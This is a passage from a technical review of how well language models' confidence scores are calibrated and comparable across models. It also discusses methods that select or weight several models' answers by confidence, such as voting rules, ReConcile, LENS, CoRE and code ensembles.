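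On agent tasks, a model's later estimate of its own work may be no better than its earlier one. When Kaddour and colleagues showed the finished repair to an agent built on the same model, the AUROC of its estimates was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini, slightly lower than for estimates made before the attempt. The differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign of the improvement a cascade needs. Asking the agent to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but did not help GPT.

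Lu and colleagues suggest that routers might do better if they could see part of a model's attempt, but confidence estimates made partway through were also weak in tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts. The average drop was 0.46 in attempts that succeeded and 0.38 in those that failed, so a system that switched models whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned many successful attempts.

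## Why equal confidence from two models does not mean equal accuracy

In Fradkin and Krishnan's auction, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks, but Gemini's average stated chance of success was about 30 points higher. Comparing these averages directly would suggest that Gemini was much stronger.

### When two models' scores are comparable

A shared threshold treats a score of 0.8 as the same evidence whichever model gave it. This is correct only if the two calibration curves coincide:

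$$g_A(s) = g_B(s)\quad\text{for every score } s.$$

Two models' confidence scores can be comparable even if neither model is calibrated. If both are right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.8 and 75% of the time at 0.9, their scores are too high, but equal confidence still means equal accuracy.

Choosing between two answers seems to need less, only that the higher score always goes with an accuracy at least as high:

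$$s > t \;\Rightarrow\; g_A(s) \ge g_B(t)\ \text{ and }\ g_B(s) \ge g_A(t).$$

Choosing the answer with the higher score works only if that answer is always at least as likely to be right. In practice, this condition is nearly as strict as requiring equal scores to mean equal accuracy. Suppose that at scores around 0.80, A is right 70% of the time and B 85%. If both models use finely graded scores, A's score will sometimes be 0.801 when B's is 0.800, and the selector will return the answer that is less likely to be right. So if the scores are continuous and accuracy doesn't jump as the score changes, the first condition implies the second. The first is looser only when the scores are coarse. If A uses only 0.7 and 0.9 and B uses only 0.8, B's accuracy can lie anywhere between A's two accuracies.

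Good discrimination inside each model doesn't make the scores comparable. Consider two models that each give half of their answers a higher score and half a lower one:

| | Higher score | Right at that score | Lower score | Right at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 90% | 0.85 | 50% |
| Model B | 0.70 | 90% | 0.40 | 50% |

Models A and B are each right 70% of the time and each have an AUROC of 0.74. Maximum-confidence selection always returns A's answer, even when A reports its lower score, 0.85, and B reports its higher score, 0.70. If neither model's score helps predict whether the other is right, a selector that knew the calibration curves would reach 80% accuracy, because at least one model gives its higher score on three quarters of the questions. AUROC doesn't detect this problem because it compares a model's answers only with that model's other answers.

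*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) also found that models with similar ability can differ in how reliable their confidence ratings are. Four models predicted whether they would refuse a request, rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5, and then received the request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally good at separating the requests they would refuse from those they would answer. Their sensitivity, which measures this ability without using the ratings and is 0 at chance, was 3.29 and 3.25. However, predictions rated 5 were right 76.3% of the time for Llama and 98.3% for Claude. Each model gave most of its predictions a 5, so their ratings would often tie in a selector that compares them. Llama's top-rated predictions were also less accurate than its predictions overall, which were right 80.0% of the time.

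### How much models differ

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 new four-option questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random and states 25% has an expected Brier score of

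$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

The scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models scored worse than calibrated guessing, although all five got more than half of the questions right.

Brier scores reward accuracy as well as calibration, so comparing calibration is fairer between models with equal accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 69% right, but Gemini's expected calibration error was 0.198 and Claude's was 0.096. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall.

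*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy varied greatly across question sets. On logic puzzles from the law school admission test (LSAT-AR), Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-o3 stated almost the same average confidence, 81% and 82%, but Claude got 42% right and o3 got 97%. Only 86 of these puzzles remained after data cleaning, but sampling error can't explain such a large difference in accuracy.

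Newer models also differ in accuracy when they state similar confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) asked models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for every answer, averaging 98.5%, and got 82.9% right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence for 97 of its 123 answers, averaging 94.5%, and got 94.8% of those right. The automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, so the actual overconfidence was probably smaller.

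A separate quiz on reading charts gave a different picture:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was as confident here as with the financial documents, and this time its accuracy matched its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shared the best Brier score on *Confidence Bench*, was overconfident by more than 13 points. Good calibration on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model's confidence scores will compare with another model's on a different benchmark.

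A model can also express confidence by choosing whether to answer at all. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and doesn't penalise a model for declining. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

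These rates change what an answer is worth even if it comes with no score. The benchmark's net score $N$ is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. If $h$ is the hallucination rate and $a$ the accuracy, then $N = a - h(1-a)$, which gives

$$a = \frac{N+h}{1+h}.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on 17%, for a net score of 0.48. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%, for a net score of 0.54. Opus gave more right answers, but leaving aside partial answers, 79% of its answers were right, compared with 93% of Carbon's. The test doesn't record what confidence either model would have stated for its guesses.

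### Constant offsets and crossing curves

Some mismatches are easy to correct. If A's curve is B's curve moved 10 points along the scale, subtracting 0.10 from A's scores makes them comparable. The figures that Michael and colleagues report for separate question sets include one pair of models that comes close to this. The table gives average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), logic puzzles (LSAT-AR), reading passages (SAT-EN) and science questions (SciQ):

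| Model | BoolQ | LSAT-AR | SAT-EN | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | −3 | −15 | −22 | −15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +14 | +1 | −6 | −2 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | +12 | +38 | −21 | −10 |

Gemini's gap is 13 to 18 points higher than o3's on all four sets, so subtracting about 16 points from Gemini's scores would remove most of the difference on those sets. On the study's other two sets, the offset was about 6 points on one and zero on the other. These figures are averages over whole question sets, so the offset could differ at particular scores.

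No single correction makes Gemini's and Haiku's confidence scores comparable on both tasks. Haiku's gap between confidence and accuracy is 37 points higher than Gemini's on the logic puzzles but 15 points lower on the reading passages, so subtracting enough from Haiku's confidence to fix the first comparison would make the second worse.

Two models' calibration curves can also cross within one set of questions. Suppose B is calibrated, while A is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.5 and 76% of the time at 0.9. To match B's, A's score must rise by 0.10 at 0.5 and fall by 0.14 at 0.9. The curves of Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6 probably crossed on *Confidence Bench*. Flash-Lite was 55% accurate overall and its curve was nearly flat, so the curve must have stayed near 55%, while Opus's curve rose almost in step with its stated confidence. Flash-Lite's answers would then be more reliable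 than Opus's at low scores and less reliable at high ones.

Replacing each confidence score with the model's accuracy at that score deals with this kind of crossing, but it doesn't help when that accuracy depends on the type of question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 81% confidence on the logic puzzles, where it got 42% right, and 84% on the reading passages, where it got 98% right. A correction for Sonnet would also have to account for the type of question.

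### Difficulty

Michael and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the hard-easy effect, long known from studies of people. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. To vary difficulty alone, they asked models to estimate an American's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true probability. On average, the models stated a 34.2% probability of being within 1 year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and an 80.5% probability of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

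The strength of the effect depended on the model. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty. The slope is 1 if confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all and 0 if it follows difficulty fully. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have learned the life tables, because its reasoning showed strong signs of them on 71% of the questions, but its slope was the same on the 45 questions with no such signs.

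The same question can be hard for one model in a pool and easy for another, in which case the weaker model overstates its confidence and the stronger one understates it. On the logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B stated 90% confidence but got 38% right, while o3 stated 82% and got 97% right.

### Training with rewards

Before any fine-tuning, a language model learns by minimising the negative log-probability of each next token. Suppose that two answers are possible and that, given everything the model can detect, one of them is right 60% of the time. If the model gives that answer probability $p$, its expected loss is

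$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Training by likelihood thus pulls the probability towards the true frequency. Training by reward works on whole answers. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Real training usually stops short of that limit, and where it stops may differ from one company's models to another's.

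The evidence fits this account for token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense review work showing that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning, and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. The 13-point rise in calibration error that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured in six open models is one example. The review also cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that most benchmarks reward guessing by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Operators can't easily look up a particular model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none gave calibration figures.

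Stated confidence is a separate output, and reward training doesn't always damage it. Companies generally train reasoning models heavily with rewards, yet on the age-at-death questions, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. Memorised life tables may account for part of the difference. On *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting.

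### Answer format, wording and rounding

A random guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question, a fifth of the time with five options, and almost never on an open question. If the score is a probability normalised over the options, the top option can't score below 0.5 with two options or 0.2 with five. A calibration curve fitted on true-or-false questions therefore has no values for scores below 0.5.

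Models' stated confidence often stays well above the random-guess rate when their accuracy falls towards it. On the five-option logic puzzles, five of the six chat models got between 29% and 38% right but stated confidence between 64% and 90%. Models can also be underconfident. The prompt for *Confidence Bench* explained that 25 meant a random guess, and on its unknowable questions strong models often stated 25% but were right far more often than that. These comparisons differ in subject matter as well as format, so they don't show how much of the error the format causes.

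Prompt wording also shifts the curves, as Kim and Kang's comparisons showed with the answers held fixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. A redesigned confidence prompt lowered the calibration error of every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested, in both an older and a newer generation. The models' scores would stay comparable if a change of wording moved them all equally, but models can respond very unequally to the same format, as the bias towards answers presented as the model's own showed.

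Rounding has a smaller effect. In the age-at-death test, 91% of the chat models' stated probabilities were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models and 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% reports 0.90 for estimates from about 0.875 to 0.925, so the selector would choose another model's 0.91 over an estimate of 0.92 that had been rounded to 0.90. The rounding error is at most 2.5 points, far less than the gaps between models in the table above. Two models that both round will also often tie, so the selector needs another rule to choose between them.

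### Answer length and tokens

Token-probability confidence also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. The geometric mean, which Kim and Kang use, keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long, but it does not remove this dependence. The model in the earlier example wrote 1913 as two tokens and scored 0.6. A second model that writes 1913 as one token with the same total probability, 0.36, scores 0.36. The first model looks much more confident, even though both are equally likely to write 1913.

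Written reasoning also makes confidence harder to compare between models. Michael and colleagues point out that a model that has already named option C in its reasoning gives C a very high probability as its final answer. In the three models whose token probabilities they examined, those probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated. In a pool, a model that reasons in writing before answering would therefore tend to get higher confidence scores than one that answers directly, whether or not it is more accurate.

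### Language and subject

Hossen and colleagues' cascade escalated some languages more than others, which suggests that a score can mean different things in different languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) measured this for seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of MMLU questions that professionals translated into 16 African languages. The AUROC of token-probability confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages but not in English, so which score is better can depend on the query's language.

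Difficulty explains at least part of the drop. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, the AUROC gap almost vanished because confidence also ranked answers to those English questions poorly. Matching questions by their difficulty in English left most of the gap. But the models still got fewer of the African-language versions right at almost every difficulty level, so this comparison can't separate the effect of less reliable confidence from that of harder questions.

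The topic also affects each model's accuracy differently. In Gondil's study, the two Claude models predicted their own refusals with 99% to 100% accuracy on requests about hate speech, while GPT-5.2 did worst on that topic, at 82%. Across all topics, 80% of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions had the top confidence rating.

Grimbly also calculated that a model could answer 7.6% of African-language questions (interval 5.1% to 10.4%) without exceeding its English error rate, if it answered only the ones it was most confident about. Recalibrating the scores separately for each language lowered the calibration error but didn't raise that share, because the answers stayed in the same order of confidence.

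## Choosing or weighting the answers of several models by confidence

An ensemble has an answer and a score from every model and needs a rule for turning them into one answer. Suppose three models answer the treaty question again. This time, model A answers 1912 with a score of 0.92, while B and C both answer 1913, with scores of 0.81 and 0.64. The year the system returns depends on the rule, even if all three scores are perfectly calibrated.

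### The rules

Write $a_i$ for model $i$'s answer and $c_i$ for its score. Maximum-confidence selection returns

$$\hat a = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i c_i,$$

which is 1912 here. A majority vote ignores the scores and returns 1913. Confidence-weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

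The totals are 1.45 for 1913 and 0.92 for 1912. With only three models, this rule rarely differs from a majority vote. One model can outweigh two that agree only if its score is higher than the sum of theirs, which can't happen when every score is above 0.5. The weights matter mainly when all three models disagree, and then the rule is the same as maximum-confidence selection.

Log-odds weighting has a stronger justification. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush asked how a group should decide between two options when its members differ in ability. As *Ranking of weighted majority rules* recounts, they proved that if each member's chance $p_i$ of being right is known, the best rule is always a weighted vote with weights

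$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The proof takes a few lines if the members err independently and the two options are equally likely beforehand. Let group $S$ vote for one option and group $T$ for the other. The first option is at least as likely to be right when

$$\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\in T}(1-p_i)\;\ge\;\prod_{i\in T}p_i\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_i).$$

Dividing both sides by the product of all the $(1-p_i)$ leaves the product of the odds $p_i/(1-p_i)$ over group $S$ on the left and over group $T$ on the right. Berend and Sapir use this form in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum of weights $\log(p_i/(1-p_i))$.

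If 1912 and 1913 are the only options and the scores are the true chances of being right, A's vote for 1912 weighs 2.44 and the other two votes, for 1913, weigh 1.45 + 0.58 = 2.03. The rule returns 1912, which has a 60% chance of being right. If there are $K$ options and each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, every weight grows by $\log(K-1)$. With four options, 1913 wins by 4.22 to 3.54, because two models are less likely to pick the same wrong answer by chance.

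When two models choose between two options, log-odds weighting picks the answer with the higher score. Maximum-confidence selection is therefore the best rule for two independent, calibrated models, but with three or more it ignores agreement between them. Log-odds weights also rise steeply as scores approach 1, from 2.20 at 0.90 to 4.60 at 0.99 and infinity at 1, so one overconfident model can decide the vote. Models that share errors violate the independence assumption. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed two rules for voters whose reliability varies and whose answers are correlated, and report that both beat standard baselines.

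Weighting helps most when the voters differ in accuracy. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this by using different prompts as voters and weighting each by its accuracy. Weighting beat a plain majority vote by 4.4 percentage points in the 7 settings where the prompts' accuracy varied most, and by 1.1 points in the other 53. These gains are probably overstated, because the weights were calculated from the test questions.

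Confidence scores can also help when all the votes come from one model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 samples per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting the votes by stated confidence beat a plain majority vote, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), confidence-weighted voting over repeated attempts consistently helped one model more than another, although the two had nearly the same accuracy on a single attempt.

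### Following the more confident person

Psychologists tested maximum-confidence selection on people before anyone applied it to language models. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked participants to answer two-option questions alone and rate their confidence. Because some people are habitually more confident than others, Koriat rescaled the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. Koriat then paired the participants in the analysis and took the more confident member's answer to each question.

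| Task | Better member of the pair | More confident member on each question | Less confident member on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the odd target | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Longer line, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Longer line, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Larger shape, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Larger shape, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

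In the first task, choosing the more confident member's answer was more accurate than relying on the better member in 18 of 19 pairs. Using the raw ratings gave a similar result. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%. On questions that most people got wrong, the rule did worse than either member alone, and choosing the less confident member's answer would have been more accurate.

Koriat's explanation is that people judge an answer by sampling considerations from memory, and their confidence reflects how consistently those considerations favour it. Most people draw on the same considerations, so they are more confident in the popular answer whether or not it is correct. When two people disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. Measuring a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agree has a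 similar weakness, as Ding found when GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

Using the rule therefore requires a way to recognise misleading questions in advance. Ralph Hertwig, quoted by The Psychologist, called this an important question for future research. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) concluded that when one person judges the same question repeatedly and the kind of question is unknown, averaging the judgments is safer than choosing the more confident one.

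Koriat had the same people repeat the line and shape tasks a week later. Choosing each person's more confident answer raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.5% on the questions most people got right. One person's two answers were strongly correlated (0.63), while those of two different people were almost independent (0.02). This suggests that combining different models helps more than combining repeated samples from one. However, Bahrami, Olsen and Latham found that when pairs of people could discuss a visual task, pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member.

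### Rescaled and learned scores

Models' stated scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so raw weights barely differ. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, spread them out before voting. Their system combines ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a score, then reads what the others wrote and answers again, for up to three rounds. The system weights each vote by

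$$f(c)=\begin{cases}1.0 & c=1\\ 0.8 & 0.9\le c<1\\ 0.5 & 0.8\le c<0.9\\ 0.3 & 0.6<c<0.8\\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the treaty example, 1912 gets 0.8 and 1913 gets 0.5 + 0.3, so they tie. If model B or C had been slightly less confident, 1913 would have lost, whereas with raw weights it would still have won. The function is the same for all three models, so it can't correct differences in calibration between them.

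On 100 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, maximum-confidence selection scored 74.7%, a majority vote 77.1% and the rescaled vote 79.0%. This ranking is plausible, but the scores differ by only a few questions. In another comparison on the same benchmark, a majority vote scored 76% and a vote with raw scores 78%.

Before any discussion, the weighted vote scored 74.3%, only slightly above the 73.7% of Claude 2, the best single model. After two rounds of discussion, the vote scored 79.0% and the individual models between 76.7% and 77.7%, so most of the gain came from the discussion. On the full StrategyQA test set, the system scored 78.4% and a single call to Claude 2 scored 72.7%.

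This comparison does not hold the number of calls equal, because the system makes three, six or nine calls per question. Chen, Saha and Bansal tested a majority vote over nine samples, but only with ChatGPT, which was weaker than Claude 2 on all five of the main benchmarks. That vote reached 74.7% on StrategyQA and 85.7% on GSM8K, where the three-model system reached 85.3%. Three copies of Claude 2 debating one another were a weak baseline, since they got only 71.3% on StrategyQA, less than a single call to Claude 2. Nobody tested a majority vote over the same number of independent samples from Claude 2, so whether the system beats the best model with an equal number of calls remains unknown.

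Guo (2025), in *LENS*, replaces the stated score with a learned one. For each model, the method takes the hidden state of the last token at every layer and passes it through the model's output layer. This gives the probabilities the model would assign to the answer options if it stopped at that layer. A linear classifier then turns the probabilities from all layers, $f_i$, into a score:

$$c_i = \sigma(W_i f_i).$$

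Each classifier learns from questions with known answers to predict whether its own model is right. The system then returns the answer with the highest score $c_i$. Because every classifier estimates the same thing, the scores should be easier to compare than raw probabilities, at least on questions like those in training.

Guo tested five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on six datasets, with 250 questions for training and 250 for testing each time:

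| Dataset | Majority vote | Highest raw probability | Highest learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| BoolQ | 78.2% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| PrOntoQA | 46.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| ProofWriter | 75.3% | 68.7% | 75.2% |
| SWAG | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| MathQA | 24.7% | 22.7% | 25.2% |

Choosing by raw probability did worse than a majority vote on three datasets, and by 6.6 points on ProofWriter. Choosing by the learned score removed this deficit, but outside BoolQ it beat the better of the two simple rules by at most 1.5 points, or about four questions. Guo doesn't report how the five models did alone, so we can't tell whether the ensemble beat the best of them, let alone at equal cost.

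An ensemble can score higher than the average of its models and still score lower than the best one, so comparing it only with the average can make it look better than it is. *Roundtable Policy* (2025), which combines models through a confidence-weighted consensus, reports its gains over the average of the single models unless it states otherwise.

Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, use confidence to decide which models to include in an average. Their method, MUSE, handles yes-or-no questions. It samples each model ten times and takes the share of "yes" answers as that model's probability. It then adds models to a group in order of confidence, starting with the one whose probability is furthest from 0.5. Once the group has reached a minimum size, MUSE stops when adding the next model would increase disagreement by more than a set tolerance. It returns the group's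 average probability.

The paper reports AUROC and calibration but does not compare accuracy at equal cost, and the results are mixed. When predicting whether a hospital stay would last at least three days, MUSE reached an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the best single model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best single model reached 0.73 using answer likelihoods. MUSE matched this only when Kruse and colleagues used just the two strongest models. With all four, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.59, so starting from the most confident model did not stop the weaker models from lowering the AUROC.

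### When every model scores every answer

A model's score for its own answer depends on that model's scale. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, avoid comparing such scores by having all the models score all the answers. Each model $i$ reads an answer $Y$ and computes $\ell_i(Y)$, the average log-probability it would have given the answer's tokens. The score is the mean of these over the $N$ models:

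$$S(Y) = \frac{\ell_1(Y) + \ell_2(Y) + \dots + \ell_N(Y)}{N}.$$

Suppose model A scores its own answer −0.1 and B's answer −0.4, while model B scores its own answer −0.3 and A's answer −0.9. If each model scored only its own answer, A's would win, −0.1 to −0.3. Averaging the two models' scores gives −0.50 for A's answer and −0.35 for B's, so B's wins. Agrawal and colleagues use the score only to break ties. If one answer has the most votes, the system returns it without scoring.

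Scoring takes little compute. It requires $N^2$ passes, but each pass processes all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel, while writing a new answer takes one pass per token. The method requires token probabilities from every model, which rules out many commercial ones.

Agrawal and colleagues call this score "calibrated log-likelihood", but it measures consensus, not calibration, because the method never checks the scores against the right answers. Averaging removes the advantage an answer gets from being scored only by a model that gives high scores. If model A's log-probabilities are all 0.2 too high, every candidate's average rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. But if A's log-probabilities vary more widely than B's, A has more influence on the ranking. A wrong answer still gets a high score if all the models give it a high probability.

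The tests used Qwen2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Qwen was the strongest. On GSM8K, Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of spending nine calls per question:

| Nine calls spent on | Random tie-breaking | Tie-breaking by consensus score | Best possible selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine samples of Qwen | 82.6% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| Three samples of each model | 76.2% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
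| Three rounds of debate among the models | 81.0% | 84.9% | 90.0% |

Pooling samples from three models was 5.4 points worse than sampling the best model, Qwen, nine times. Even a perfect selector would have done worse with the mixed pool, because the weaker models' samples added fewer correct answers than the Qwen samples they replaced. When the three models debated, they beat nine samples of Qwen by 2.3 points with the same number of calls. It's unclear how much of that gain came from using different models, because the test didn't include Qwen debating with itself.

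On ARC, a set of school science questions, one answer from each model with consensus tie-breaking reached 89.0% accuracy, while three samples from Qwen, the best single model, reached 86.0% with the same number of calls. The pool's lead depended on the consensus scoring, since random tie-breaking gave 83.9%. On six MMLU subjects, consensus scoring raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 57.9% without debate and from 56.5% to 59.0% with it, but the table has no single-model baseline.

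One GSM8K result looks unreliable. With one answer per model, consensus tie-breaking raised accuracy from 47.9% to 70.0%, the same as a perfect selector. Using the score on every question, not only the ties, gave 71.0%, but no selector can beat a perfect one if the figures come from the same answers. Agrawal and colleagues note that the method helps less as the number of samples grows, because ties become rare.

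### Weighting token by token

Several models can write one answer together, instead of the system choosing among finished answers. At each step, the system averages the models' probabilities for the next token and uses the average to pick the token. Different models split text into different tokens, so before averaging, the system maps every assistant model's tokens to the vocabulary of one main model. Errors in this mapping can spoil the answer. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a wrong match put a space in the middle of "epinephrine".

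Their method, CoRE, reduces such errors with two sets of weights. Let $\tilde p_i(v)$ be assistant $i$'s mapped probability for token $v$, and let $p^*(v)$ be the plain average over all the models. The token weight falls as the two move apart:

$$s_i(v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_i(v)-p^*(v)|}{\sigma}\right).$$

With the default $\sigma$ of 0.5, a token whose probability is 0.35 away from the average keeps half of its weight, and one that is 0.05 away keeps 90%. Each model also gets an overall weight, normalised so that the weights add up to 1:

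$$m_i \propto \frac{\sum_v s_i(v)}{H(\tilde p_i)},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. The system chooses the next token from

$$p_{\text{ens}}(v) = m_{\text{main}}\,p_{\text{main}}(v) + \sum_i m_i\, s_i(v)\,\tilde p_i(v).$$

Zeng and colleagues describe $m_i$ as rewarding both agreement and confidence. But if the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, as in the formula, agreement hardly affects it. The absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the sum is always within 4 of the vocabulary size, which is in the tens of thousands. The model weight is then almost exactly proportional to $1/H$, so the most confident model has the most influence at each step. Agreement still affects the result through the token weights.

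Zeng and colleagues added CoRE to four existing methods of mapping tokens. For each dataset, they used the three best-scoring models out of five with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the four methods. The SAMSum figures measure word overlap with a reference summary, and the others are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Best single model | Three models without CoRE | Three models with CoRE |
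|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7 | 81.7–83.0 | 83.2–84.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 86.9 | 82.3–87.4 | 87.3–87.8 |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 50.1 | 42.2–48.0 | 49.6–50.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.1 | 59.6–73.0 | 72.9–74.0 |
| Natural Questions | 28.9 | 22.2–29.1 | 29.1–29.9 |
| MMLU | 71.3 | 66.7–71.1 | 69.8–70.9 |

CoRE made the ensembles much less likely to score well below the best single model, as they often did without it, but their gain over that model was small. Averaged over the six datasets, the best single model for each scored 65.3, and the CoRE ensembles scored between 65.5 and 65.8. On MMLU, no CoRE ensemble beat the best single model. The ensembles run three models for every token, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare them with sampling the best model several times, so there is no evidence that they do better with the same compute.

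### Choosing which programs to test

Programming tasks allow a different kind of selection, because a system can run several candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) used ten open models from five families, five with about 7 billion parameters and five with 12 to 16 billion. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. A selection rule then picked ten of the pooled programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten passed.

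On 454 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the best of five small models solved 130 with ten of its own programs. The first two programs from each of the five together solved 142, with no confidence score. The small models are similar in size, so combining them beat the best one with roughly equal compute. Qwen3-14B, the best model overall, solved 155 alone. Counting a problem as solved if at least one model solved it, the five small models solved 154 and all ten models solved 185.

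Choosing programs by confidence solved far fewer problems. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues had every model in the ensemble score every program, as in the consensus score above, and added up the results. They divided by the program's length in bytes instead of tokens, which makes models with different tokens easier to compare. With the small models, testing the ten programs with the highest token-probability confidence solved 106 problems, 24 fewer than the best small model alone. With all ten models, this rule solved 116 problems, compared with 169 when one program was taken from each model. High-scoring programs may well be close variants of one another, in which case testing ten of them adds little to testing the first.

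How well choosing by confidence works depends on the task. On Defects4J, a set of bugs from Java projects, the best single model repaired 112 of 525. With all ten models, choosing by confidence repaired 116, or 122 when the score was entropy per byte, while using one program from each model repaired only 97. But the confidence rule chose from 100 programs per bug and the best single model wrote only ten, so these results don't show an advantage for the same number of programs.

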